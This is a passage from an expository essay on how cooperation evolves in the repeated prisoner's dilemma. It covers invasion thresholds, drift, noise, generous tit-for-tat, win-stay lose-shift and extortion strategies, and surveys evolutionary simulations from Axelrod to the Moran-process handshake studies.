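The condition on w explains how reciprocity can last once everyone practises it, but not how it starts. Always defect also resists any single newcomer, whatever the payoffs and however high w is. Nobody can earn more than 1 point a round against a player who never cooperates. At w = 0.9, two defectors expect 10 points each from a match, while a lone tit-for-tat player expects 9 against a defector because it scores 0 in the first round.

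Axelrod showed that tit-for-tat can enter a population of defectors if it arrives in a small cluster whose members have some of their meetings with one another. When w is 0.9, each of those meetings is worth 30 points to a newcomer, and each meeting with a defector is worth 9. If p is the share of a newcomer's meetings that are with other newcomers, its average score is 30p + 9(1 − p). This exceeds the 10 points that defectors earn with one another when p is more than 1/21, just under 5 per cent. At Axelrod's payoffs the general threshold is (1 − w)/(3 − w), which is 1/201 when w is 0.99 and 1/7 when w is 2/3.

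This works only if the newcomers meet one another more often than they would by chance. When everyone meets at random, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share of the population is above a tipping point, which is one in nine for six-round matches and 1/17 at w = 0.9. In a population of a million, 1/17 is nearly 59,000 players, while a cluster might have a few dozen.

Clustering does not help defectors in the same way. A group of them entering a tit-for-tat population would earn 14 points from each match with a native and 10 from each match within the group, while the natives would earn 30 from each match with one another. No other strategy can gain by clustering there either. Because 2R > T + S, two copies of one strategy can never average more than 3 points each per round, which the natives already earn.

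### Ties and drift

A strategy passes Axelrod's test if no newcomer can do better than the natives, even if some do equally well. In a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 30 points a match, like everyone else, because nobody ever defects. Selection neither favours nor removes the newcomer's strategy, so its share of the population rises or falls by chance, which biologists call drift. In a finite population, that share can drift a long way.

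If always cooperate drifts to a large enough share of a tit-for-tat population, defectors can invade. At w = 0.9, a constant defector expects 14 points against tit-for-tat and 50 against always cooperate. Once always cooperate makes up more than 4/9 of the population, the defector averages more than the 30 points that cooperators earn from one another, and it spreads. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting can invade when always cooperate makes up only about 26 per cent. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer allows another strategy to invade that could not have done so alone.

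Evolutionary stability is the stricter standard, under which no rare alternative can spread. Tit-for-tat fails it, as does every other strategy. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, established this for all pure strategies, meaning those that never choose at random. Brembs (1996), in the review *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, works through an example with two newcomers, tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat. The second plays tit-for-tat but opens with a defection.

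Tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-tat behave identically while everyone cooperates. Their scores differ if copying errors keep producing a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. Tit-for-tat retaliates, which sets off alternating defections, and at w = 0.9 it earns an expected 23.7 points against such a player. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate, so both players cooperate from then on and it earns an expected 27. This small advantage lets it spread. But suspicious tit-for-tat earns 32 points against tit-for-two-tats, more than the 30 that tit-for-two-tats players earn from one another. When tit-for-two-tats reaches about two-thirds of the population, suspicious tit-for-tat spreads too.

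The general proof uses the same weakness. When all players use one pure strategy, some situations never arise, so a twin strategy that differs only in those situations earns exactly as much. A rare third strategy can then create one of those situations, and the twin can be chosen to do better in it. At Axelrod's payoffs this works whenever w is above 1/3. Brembs adds that Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that choose at random.

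Populations of defectors are just as vulnerable to invasion. Among constant defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat always defects and earns the same 10 points as they do, so its share of the population can grow by chance. Once that share reaches about 7 per cent, a lone tit-for-tat player earns more than the constant defectors at w = 0.9, without needing a cluster. According to García and van Veelen, some path of this kind leads out of every equilibrium when the game is long enough, so populations should cycle between cooperation and defection. They add that more sophisticated strategies would not stop the cycling, and that the amount of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise.

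### The folk theorem and Binmore's criticism

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. According to the folk theorem, if w is high enough, players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain in equilibrium any achievable pair of average scores that gives each of them more than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria.

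Some of these equilibria are unfair, because the threat of retaliation can sustain an unequal arrangement just as it can sustain an equal one. Suppose that one player always cooperates, the other repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once, and both will defect forever if either departs from this pattern. The player who defects every third round averages 3.67 points a round and the other averages 2. The player averaging 2 would prefer a better deal, but breaking the pattern would leave it with 1 point a round from then on.

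In a review of Axelrod's 1997 book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the economist Ken Binmore complains that admirers credited Axelrod with discovering that repetition can sustain cooperation, which several game theorists had already shown in the early 1950s by proving the folk theorem. The theorem leaves open which of the many equilibria a population will reach, and Binmore credits Axelrod with making evolution the standard way to approach that question.

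Binmore's larger objection is that Axelrod's conclusions about tit-for-tat did not follow from either the theory or the simulations. He draws on work by Bruce Linster, who repeated Axelrod's simulation of later generations. Tit-for-tat finished as the most common program but made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. When Linster systematically varied the starting mixture of the 63 programs, tit-for-tat was most common only about a quarter of the time. When he started instead with the 26 simplest rules, those that a machine with at most two internal states can follow, the unforgiving grim trigger often made up more than half the population.

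Binmore also rejects most of Axelrod's explanation for tit-for-tat's success. He argues that niceness does not last if a few exploitable players keep arriving, because a strategy then does better by defecting first to find out who tolerates it. He thinks clarity matters only insofar as it lets a strategy recognise its own copies. He accepts that a strategy must retaliate, but only in games between two players. In a larger group, someone other than the victim can punish the defector.

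Much of this criticism is right, though it applies more to Axelrod's advice than to his mathematics. Axelrod proved that always defecting resists invasion and noted that many strategies usually do. But he had no reason to expect evolution to settle on tit-for-tat in particular. Binmore's preferred alternative, which opens by defecting, has a similar problem because, by his own account, it can take over the population or disappear from it, depending on the starting mixture.

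### What one mistake does

All of these proofs assume that players carry out their moves without error. With noise, as in the rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, one mistaken defection is enough to make two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, points out that another mistake may restore cooperation or lead both players to defect constantly.

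The long-run cost is easy to work out. Two tit-for-tat players are always in one of three patterns: both cooperating, alternating, or both defecting. A mistake by either player ends mutual cooperation and starts the alternation, and a mistake by either player does the same to mutual defection. In the alternating pattern one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the one due to defect makes the mistake, both cooperate. If the other one does, both defect. The alternating pattern is thus as easy to leave as the other two, but its exits divide equally between them, so over a long match the players spend half their rounds alternating and a quarter in each of the other patterns. The average is

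¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round.

Two players who chose each move by coin toss would also average 2.25. This average does not depend on how rare mistakes are, as long as the match is long enough. With a 1 per cent error rate, the first mistake arrives after about 50 rounds on average, so scores fall much less in short matches. Tit-for-tat won again when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading the other player's last move. But as a strategy spreads through a population, it plays its own copies more often, and a poor score against itself then greatly lowers its average.

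Mistakes can help stability by breaking ties between strategies. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate, for example, tie because the situations in which they would act differently never arise. If players make mistakes, every situation arises sooner or later. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a sequel to the 1987 result, proves that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable. The strategy has to be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that only a mistake could produce.

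Always defect passes this test because the best response to a player who will always defect is to defect. Tit-for-tat fails because it retaliates after a partner's accidental defection. The two players then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round each, whereas overlooking the accident would restore 3.

Sigmund discusses a repaired version, contrite tit-for-tat, which keeps track of who is in the wrong. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing and accepts one retaliation without answering it, after which both players go back to cooperating. Contrite tit-for-tat invades a population of defectors as easily as tit-for-tat does, and it is the best reply to itself after any mistaken move. But it does not protect against mistaken beliefs. If a player wrongly thinks that its partner has defected, it punishes the partner, the partner sees an unprovoked defection,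 and the two go on punishing each other because each believes it is in the right.

### How much to forgive

A simpler repair is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. Forgiving more often ends feuds sooner but punishes defection less, so the best q is the highest one that does not reward exploitation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published the formula for this q in 1992. For very long matches with Axelrod's payoffs, two checks are enough to derive it.

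- *One defection.* A partner that defects once gains 2 points in that round. In the next round it cooperates again, and generous tit-for-tat retaliates with probability 1 − q, which would cost the partner 3 points. The defection does not pay if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.
- *Constant defection.* A partner that always defects earns 5 points in a share q of rounds and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1 + 4q. This stays at or below 3 if q is at most 1/2.

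Both limits have to hold, so the answer is 1/3. A mistake between two generous players now leads to only two more defections on average. If mistakes are rare, the players' long-run score is close to 3.

In a long match against a constant defector, generous tit-for-tat earns only 2/3 of a point a round, while tit-for-tat earns about 1, because generous tit-for-tat cooperates a third of the time and scores nothing in those rounds. Even if matches never end, a generous cluster can grow among defectors only if more than one in seven of its members' meetings are with each other, while a strict tit-for-tat cluster needs hardly any. This suggests that strict reciprocity has to displace the defectors before generous reciprocity can do well. When generous tit-for-tat forgives at a rate of exactly 1/3, forgiving a mistake and punishing it bring the same reward, so more lenient players can spread by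 random drift.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Another simple rule is win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. It repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0), so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they did not. Binmore's tat-for-tit is the same rule, except that it opens with a defection.

Two players using this rule recover from a mistake in two rounds. Here player A defects by accident in round 2.

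| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C 3 | D 5 | D 1 | C 3 |
| B | C 3 | C 0 | D 1 | C 3 |

A got 5 points in round 2, so it repeats its defection. B got 0, so it switches to defecting. Both then get 1 point, so both return to cooperating. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists the sixteen strategies that respond to the last round without randomness. When mistakes are rare, only three of them cooperate fully with copies of themselves. Of these three, only win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium.

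Win-stay, lose-shift also prevents the drift toward unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat. If a player using this rule defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting, as it would against anyone who does not retaliate. Unconditional cooperators therefore do worse than players using the rule and cannot accumulate.

Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to the strategy of always defecting. Against a constant defector, it switches after every round and so cooperates every other round. The defector alternates between payoffs of T and P (5 and 1 with Axelrod's payoffs), for an average of (T + P)/2. Players using win-stay, lose-shift earn R from one another, and Sigmund's condition for stability is 2R > T + P. With Axelrod's payoffs both sides equal 6, so the condition just fails.

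A player that always defects against win-stay, lose-shift alternates between 5 points and 1, which averages to the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation earns. Because the 5 comes first, the defector does slightly better in any match that will eventually end. When the chance of another round (w) is 0.9, it expects 31.1 points, while win-stay, lose-shift players expect 30 against each other. This advantage is always between 1 and 2 points a match. Strictly speaking, win-stay, lose-shift is therefore unstable at the most commonly used payoffs, although a slightly larger reward for mutual cooperation would fix that if matches are long enough.

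Brembs notes that it also helps if the player cooperates after mutual defection almost always instead of always, because the constant defector then gets its 5 points a little less often. With a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, for example, the defector's long-run average drops from 3 to 2.89. The change slightly slows recovery from mistakes.

In the long run, with rare mistakes and Axelrod's payoffs, the average scores per round are as follows.

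| Strategy | Against its own copy | Against always defect | What always defect earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Grim trigger is the extreme case, since a single mistake ends cooperation more or less for good. The two strategies that repair mistakes let a constant defector earn more. Neither is good at invading a population of defectors, and Sigmund points out that win-stay, lose-shift needs a strategy such as tit-for-tat to invade first. Even under good conditions, win-stay, lose-shift does not take over completely. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives calculated long-run shares for the same sixteen strategies under continuing mutation. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff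 only slightly, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy with 26 per cent, while always defect had 10.9 per cent.

### Extortion

In 2012, more than thirty years after the tournaments, the computational biologist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found a kind of strategy that almost everyone had overlooked. Their paper *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* showed that a player using it can force a fixed relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy uses this to claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

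In one of their examples, the extortioner ensures that its average score exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 point by three times as much as its partner's does. It looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probabilities in the final column.

| Last round | Extortioner's points above 1 | Partner's points above 1 | Extortioner's minus three times partner's | Chance of cooperating next |
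|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved the result with determinants, so these strategies have the unhelpful name "zero-determinant". Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a more elementary proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, which the table illustrates. To find the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round, one starts from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, then adds the fourth column divided by 26. The fourth column therefore determines how much this chance rises or falls from one round to the next. Because the chance must stay between 0 and 1, the rises and falls must cancel over a long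 match, so the fourth column must average zero. The extortioner's average score therefore exceeds 1 point by three times as much as its partner's does, however the partner plays.

If the partner always defects, both players average 1 point. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner then averages 1.91 points, the most it can get, while the extortioner averages 3.73. A partner that adjusts its play to raise its own score therefore ends up cooperating fully, which benefits the extortioner more than the partner. Press and Dyson simulated many such learners facing an extortioner that claimed five times the partner's gain, and all of them ended up cooperating fully.

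A longer memory does not help the partner. Its only other option is to refuse, accept a lower score, and hope that the extortioner responds by lowering its demand. Tit-for-tat technically belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1, so it forces the two average scores to be equal.

Extortion succeeds only while extortioners are rare. When two of them meet, each forces its own gain above 1 point a round to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, concluded that extortion strategies cannot be evolutionarily stable for this reason. In a population of extortioners everyone earns 1 point a round, while a newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.91. Cooperators therefore spread until extortioners make up 4/9 of the population and the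 two types earn the same. That mixture does not last if other strategies are present, since a constant defector can invade it by earning 5 points a round against the cooperators.

Adami and Hintze also examined a related strategy that holds every opponent's score at 2 points a round. It beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match, by about 2.45 points a round to 2. Win-stay, lose-shift still drove it to extinction from every starting mixture they tried, because two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 points a round from each other, while two players using the controlling strategy earn only 2.

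Extortion can still affect what evolves. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners earn as much as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can drift in and allow win-stay, lose-shift to spread. Tit-for-tat plays the same role. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly reports that generous strategies replace extortioners and dominate in large populations.

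Population size matters because in a very small group, lowering a rival's payoff helps a player nearly as much as raising its own. With the payoffs that Hilbe and colleagues used, extortion did well only in populations of about ten or fewer. It could also last between two separate populations if one adapted more slowly than the other.

Extortioners could avoid scoring poorly against each other if they recognised one another, for example by a tag, and cooperated among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculated this for the strategy that holds opponents to 2 points. With a tag, that strategy drives out constant defectors once it makes up more than 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with one another, the threshold rises to 69 per cent. Rivals can also copy the tag, and the players who rely on it then have to agree on a new one.

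## Simulations in which successful programs are copied

The mathematical results mostly concern one newcomer, or a handful of strategies, facing a uniform population. A computer simulation can follow a large mixture of strategies through thousands of generations. Five such simulations, starting with Axelrod's, use much the same copying rule, in which programs that do better leave more copies. They differ mainly in where new strategies come from, which considerably affects the outcome.

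### Copying the tournament entries

After his second tournament, Axelrod applied the copying rule known as the replicator dynamics to the entries for a thousand generations. The programs never changed, so he called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary. Within about fifty generations, the lowest-ranked third of the programs had almost disappeared. Tit-for-tat was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

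Paul Harrington's program, which had come eighth, was the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament, it cooperated in 80 per cent of rounds, the lowest rate among those fifteen. For about 200 generations it multiplied along with the successful nice programs, because it earned extra points from weak ones. But the weak programs were dying out, and it could not earn those extra points from the others. By the thousandth generation it had practically vanished too.

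Three strategies are enough to show how this happens. Suppose that always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat each start with a third of a large population, and that the chance of another round after each one is 0.98, so a match lasts 50 rounds on average. The copying rule then gives these shares and average scores.

| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Score of always defect | Score of tit-for-tat |
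|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 118 | 116 |
| 3 | 27% | 36% | 37% | 105 | 113 |
| 5 | 22% | 35% | 43% | 96 | 115 |
| 7 | 20% | 28% | 52% | 92 | 122 |
| 9 | 19% | 18% | 62% | 91 | 131 |
| 13 | 20% | 4% | 76% | 92 | 146 |

A defector scores an average of 250 points against an unconditional cooperator, but only 54 against tit-for-tat and 50 against another defector. Defectors start with the highest average because a third of their partners are unconditional cooperators. As defectors are copied, unconditional cooperators become rarer and the defectors' average falls. Tit-for-tat players score an average of 150 points against one another, so their average rises as they become more common.

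Luck matters more in small populations. Hingston (2009), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma for Species*, ran the same contest with equal numbers of the three strategies, choosing each generation's parents at random but favouring high scorers. He repeated the contest 100 times for each starting size, stopping each run after 100 generations.

| Players of each strategy at the start | Runs in which always defect died out | Runs in which tit-for-tat died out | Runs in which only tit-for-tat survived |
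|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99 | 11 | 82 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 31 |

Once the defectors are gone, only drift can eliminate one of the two remaining strategies, and drift takes longer in a larger population. The last column therefore does not mean that tit-for-tat gets weaker as the population grows. In the larger populations, tit-for-tat outnumbered always cooperate by about five to one at the end, close to the limit of four to one in the calculation above.

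Hingston also ran this kind of simulation with the four best entries from a 2005 tournament and a random player. The random player always died out. The four entries were closely matched. Omega tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that breaks out of alternating retaliation, was the sole survivor most often, but in only 10 of 100 runs. All of these simulations are limited to the strategies included at the start. A strategy that dies out never returns, and no new strategy can appear that would have beaten the survivors.

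### Breeding strategies from random strings

In a study published in 1987, Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to let new strategies appear. This method searches for solutions to a problem by copying, mixing and altering strings of symbols, so he wrote each strategy as a string. A round has four possible outcomes, which means the last three rounds can have gone in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. A strategy that looks back three rounds needs one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), for each of these 64 histories. Six more letters describe three imaginary rounds before the match, to give the strategy something to respond to at the start. That makes 70 letters and about 10²¹ possible strings. Tit-for-tat has a C in the 32 places where the other player has just cooperated and a D in the other 32.

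Each run began with 20 random strings. Every string played eight programs that Axelrod had chosen from the second tournament to represent the whole field, and the strings with higher scores left more offspring. The algorithm paired the parents, swapped matching sections between them, and occasionally changed a letter at random. Axelrod did 40 runs of 50 generations each.

Most runs ended with strategies that behaved much like tit-for-tat. They kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, retaliated against a sudden defection, and resumed cooperation when the partner did. Each run tried only about a thousand of the 10²¹ possible strings, and nobody had put tit-for-tat among them, so the result is good evidence that selection against those eight opponents leads towards reciprocity.

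In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the typical strategy scored substantially better than tit-for-tat. These strategies defected at the start of the match to test the opponent's response. They then cooperated with opponents that retaliated and exploited those that did not, much as Gladstein's Tester had tried to do in 1980. Their advantage depended on facing the same eight opponents in every generation. According to Hingston, Axelrod concluded that an evolving population has no best strategy either.

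Axelrod also tried a version in which the strings played one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few random strings reciprocate and the less cooperative ones did better. The trend reversed after ten or twenty generations, as strings that returned cooperation became common enough to profit from meeting each other. This is a better test of the claim that reciprocity emerges, because no tournament entries rewarded it. But the players never made mistakes, and none could remember more than three rounds.

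### Memories that lengthen

The physicist Kristian Lindgren removed both restrictions in 1991, in a simulation that had 1 per cent noise and let a strategy's memory grow. He wrote strategies as strings of digits, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A player that remembers one move responds only to what the other player has just done. It needs two digits, one for its reply to a defection and one for its reply to cooperation, so 01 is tit-for-tat and 00 is always defect. A player that remembers two moves also responds to its own last move, so it needs four digits. Each extra move of memory doubles the length of the string. A memory of four moves, or two full rounds, takes 16 digits and allows 65,536 strategies.

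A copy could differ from its parent by having a digit flipped, by losing half its digits and with them one move of memory, or by doubling its string, for example from 01 to 0101. Doubling has no immediate effect, since 0101 still copies the other player's last move, but later flips can produce programs that use the longer memory.

Lindgren started with a population of 1,000 that used only the four shortest strategies, and everyone played everyone else. In a typical run, a few strategies held steady shares of the population for a long time, until a mutant appeared that could exploit the mixture. These strategies then collapsed, and a different mixture eventually became stable. Win-stay, lose-shift, whose string is 1001, was one of the strategies that rose and fell. Many runs ended with strategies that remembered four moves and that no further mutant displaced.

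Lindgren's most durable strategies used their extra memory to make defection unprofitable. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. Win-stay, lose-shift answers with one round of mutual defection, which only cancels that gain. Lindgren's strategies answered with two rounds before going back to cooperation, so the defector loses 4 points. A player that always defects against such a strategy earns 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33, while the strategy's own players earn close to 3 from one another. Counting two rounds of punishment requires a memory of two rounds, which tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do not have.

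Selection therefore favoured reciprocity under noise, though not in the form of tit-for-tat. Which strategy won also depended partly on the setting. With a slightly higher reward for mutual cooperation, one round of punishment would be enough, and Lindgren's players sometimes made the wrong move but never misread the other player's move. Sigmund, citing Lindgren among others, notes that so many strategies are stable in this sense that it is difficult to predict which one evolution will select.

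### The Moran process

A population of programs may be so small that a strategy can take over by luck or die out despite a good score. The Moran process is a standard model of this, with a population of fixed size N. At each step all members play one another, the model picks one member to copy with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Without mutation, the process always ends with a single strategy, and the chance that a given strategy is the one that remains is called its fixation probability. If scores made no difference, a lone newcomer would have a fixation probability of 1/N.

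In a population of one tit-for-tat player and 13 defectors, with matches of 200 rounds, the standard formula gives the tit-for-tat player a 21 per cent chance of taking over, three times the 7 per cent it would have by luck alone. In a very large population it would fail, because it earns 199 points a match and the defectors earn slightly more. In this small population, chance easily outweighs that disadvantage, which is less than 1 per cent of its score while it is alone. If it leaves one copy, the two earn 600 points each when they meet, and selection begins to favour them. A lone defector among 13 tit-for-tat players has about one chance in 10,000 of taking over.

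Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, ran this process for every pair of 164 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, with populations of 2 to 14. Always defect was the second-best invader in populations of two, where it never played a copy of itself, but it was not among the top sixteen in populations of three. Tit-for-tat was not among the top sixteen in populations of two, three or seven. The best invader in populations of seven and fourteen was a program that an algorithm had trained to score as many points as possible against many opponents. When it started as a single player among thirteen others, it took over the population in 21 per cent of runs on average. Strong invaders were generally cooperative and did not defect first, but they did retaliate.

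### Handshakes

The researchers then trained three new strategies for the Moran process. These were finite state machines, simple programs that move between a fixed number of internal states according to the other player's moves. Each candidate started with half of a small population, and an opponent from the library had the other half. The researchers produced each new generation by randomly changing the candidates that took over the population more often, averaged over 150 opponents.

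| Strategy | Population in training | Noise in training | Number of states | Opening against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 12 | none | 16 | cooperate, cooperate, defect |
| TF2 | 10 | none | 16 | cooperate, defect, defect |
| TF3 | 8 | 1% | 8 | cooperates throughout |

TF1 and TF2 each evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that shows whether the other player is of the same kind. Nobody had programmed the handshakes or rewarded them directly. If the other player made the same opening moves, TF1 cooperated, but retaliated if that player later defected. It defected against nearly everyone else. Only one other strategy in the library ever got it to cooperate, after about 20 rounds. TF2 cooperated with two library strategies that use a similar handshake, sometimes ended up cooperating with a few others, including generous tit-for-tat, and defected against the rest.

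In a match of 200 rounds, two copies of TF1 lose only 2 points each to the handshake and earn 598. A tit-for-tat player that enters a population of TF1 fails the handshake by cooperating in the third round, and from then on gets about 1 point a round, or roughly 200 in all. A player that always cooperates also fails, and TF1 exploits it at once. Harmless newcomers therefore cannot spread by drift and open the way for defectors, as they can in a population of tit-for-tat players.

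The handshake has the opposite effect when few players use it. A lone TF1 player among tit-for-tat players gets about 200 points from each match, while they get 600 from matches with one another. Knight and colleagues found a consistent pattern across the library, where the strategies best at resisting invasion used handshakes and the best invaders were trained simply to score points. Strategies that cooperate only with their own kind are harder to displace but spread less easily than those that cooperate with strangers.

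The evidence on noise is thin. TF3, the only strategy trained with mistakes, had no handshake. Mistakes do make a handshake less reliable: with 1 per cent noise, about 6 per cent of three-round openings between two copies contain at least one wrong move. But TF3 also had fewer states and was trained with a smaller population, and one training run cannot show which of these differences mattered. In addition, every contest was between only two strategies, in groups of no more than fourteen, and no new strategies arrived.

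According to Hingston, some entrants to contests in 2004 and 2005 had already used the same idea. They submitted teams of programs that identified one another by special opening moves and then colluded to help one member win, under rules that allowed several entries each. In the Moran simulations, selection produced the same device without a designer.

### Codes that turn on outsiders

Simon DeDeo and the economist John Miller, both at Carnegie Mellon University, simulated programs with limited memory that played repeated matches in pairs. DeDeo described the simulation in the Nautilus essay *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?* Successful programs passed their strategies to the next generation with occasional random changes. The researchers expected to see tit-for-tat.

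After a chaotic beginning, one program would take over the whole population for hundreds of generations and then collapse. In the run illustrated in the essay, cooperation became general at around generation 300 and broke down at around generation 450, and the population alternated between the two conditions afterwards. DeDeo and Miller worked out that the dominant programs were using their opening moves as a code, such as cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate. If the other player made exactly the same moves, both cooperated from then on. If it departed from the code at any point, the program defected for the rest of the match, even when this greatly lowered its own score. A stranger was very unlikely to hit on the sequence by accident, and players using tit-for-tat died out with all the others.

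The code also made the dominant population vulnerable. Random changes accumulated as programs copied it from one generation to the next, until members of the population no longer recognised each other and attacked their own relatives. DeDeo's follow-up in Nautilus, *When Did Tribalism Get To Be So Fashionable?* (2017), suggests why selection does not prevent this. A variant that takes less care to avoid attacking its relatives can outcompete the more careful ones, and it then destroys the cooperation that both depended on. DeDeo suspects that this could be stated as a theorem but has not proved it.

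The essay does not give the population size, the mutation rate or the number of runs, so other researchers cannot repeat the simulation from it. There seems to be no research paper on the simulation. DeDeo's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the essay under press, and neither it nor Miller's *Vitae* (2022) lists a joint paper by the two. The general pattern is still credible, since Knight and colleagues obtained handshakes with a different method and published their data. Only DeDeo reports the long eras of dominance and the sudden collapses.

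*Communication and cooperation* (Miller, Butts and Rode, 2002) helps to show how much depends on playing more than once. Its simulations evolved populations of 50 programs that played each partner once per generation. Before choosing a move, the programs could exchange non-binding signals with no fixed meaning. Cooperation broke out about 3.5 times per thousand generations and lasted 4.5 generations on average. It was present only 1.6 per cent of the time, even counting every generation in which a tenth of games were mutually cooperative. In a single game, a program can send the right signal and then defect, and its partner has no chance to respond. TF1's handshake is safer because TF1 can retaliate in later rounds.

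A program can recognise a safe partner that is not a copy of itself. DeDeo's first essay also describes programs that can read each other's source code before they move, designed by researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. CliqueBot cooperates only with a program whose code is identical to its own. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so two fair programs can cooperate even if their code differs. However, people designed both programs, and the essay gives no reason to think that selection would produce FairBot before CliqueBot.

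### What a simulation can establish

Eckhart Arnold is sceptical of this whole line of research. In *Explaining Altruism*, he runs long series of simulations in Axelrod's manner and compares such models with what biologists and social scientists have observed. He concludes that researchers have successfully applied hardly any of the many simulations of cooperation to real cases. He partly blames how easy they are to make, since anyone who can program can alter Axelrod's model a little and publish a different result. He proposes asking of each simulation whether anyone could check by observation that it simulates its subject correctly. When readers dismissed DeDeo's simulation because it was a simulation, he replied that a good model simplifies in the right way and limits speculation about causes. That is true, but we need Arnold's test to find out whether a model has simplified in the right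 way, and none of these five simulations has passed it for any real population of programs. They show that copying by score can produce reciprocity from random strings, and that it can also produce groups that cooperate internally and attack everyone else. The second result refutes the claim that competition among copied programs must lead to general cooperation. The simulations don't show how often either outcome would occur outside them.

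### Which kind of cooperation emerges

Tit-for-tat wins when it is included from the start, players make no mistakes, and enough of the other strategies retaliate or cooperate that exploiters run out of victims. Something close to it also evolves from random strategies under similar conditions, as in most of Axelrod's 40 runs. When strategies in the population keep changing, tit-for-tat's success is often temporary. Sigmund describes simulations in which the computer occasionally introduces a few players with a new, randomly chosen strategy that responds to the last round. The simulations unfold differently, but they frequently end with win-stay, lose-shift in the majority, after tit-for-tat or grim trigger has suppressed the defectors.

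Mistakes are the main reason some other form of reciprocity takes over, and the kind of mistake matters too. *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Miller) found that quite different strategies evolved depending on whether players received accurate reports of each other's moves. *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2011) included errors in both making and perceiving moves. As errors became more likely, the evolved programs became simpler, reciprocated less and tolerated fewer defections. So more noise does not necessarily lead to more forgiveness, although generous tit-for-tat might suggest that it does.

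Cooperation may also fail to emerge. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, evolved strategies defined by their probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of a round. Their populations settled on either cooperation or defection, and changing the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones, or the length of memory could switch them from one to the other. A good strategy therefore does not guarantee a cooperative population, since these settings belong to the environment rather than the strategies.

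Programs can restrict cooperation to their own group only if they can remember the opening of a match and matches are long enough to make up for the points lost in exchanging the code. Copying must also be accurate enough for relatives to keep sharing the code, and there must be enough relatives to meet. Such a group is hard for outsiders to enter, whether they would exploit it or cooperate. Choosing partners can have a similar effect without any code. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) proves, for any game, that a type of player that cares first about being matched with its own type, and then about the pair's joint payoff, can come to dominate a population whose members choose their partners. It proves the same for some types without this preference for their own kind, so selection can favour closed groups but does not make them inevitable.

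## How well the model fits self-replicating software

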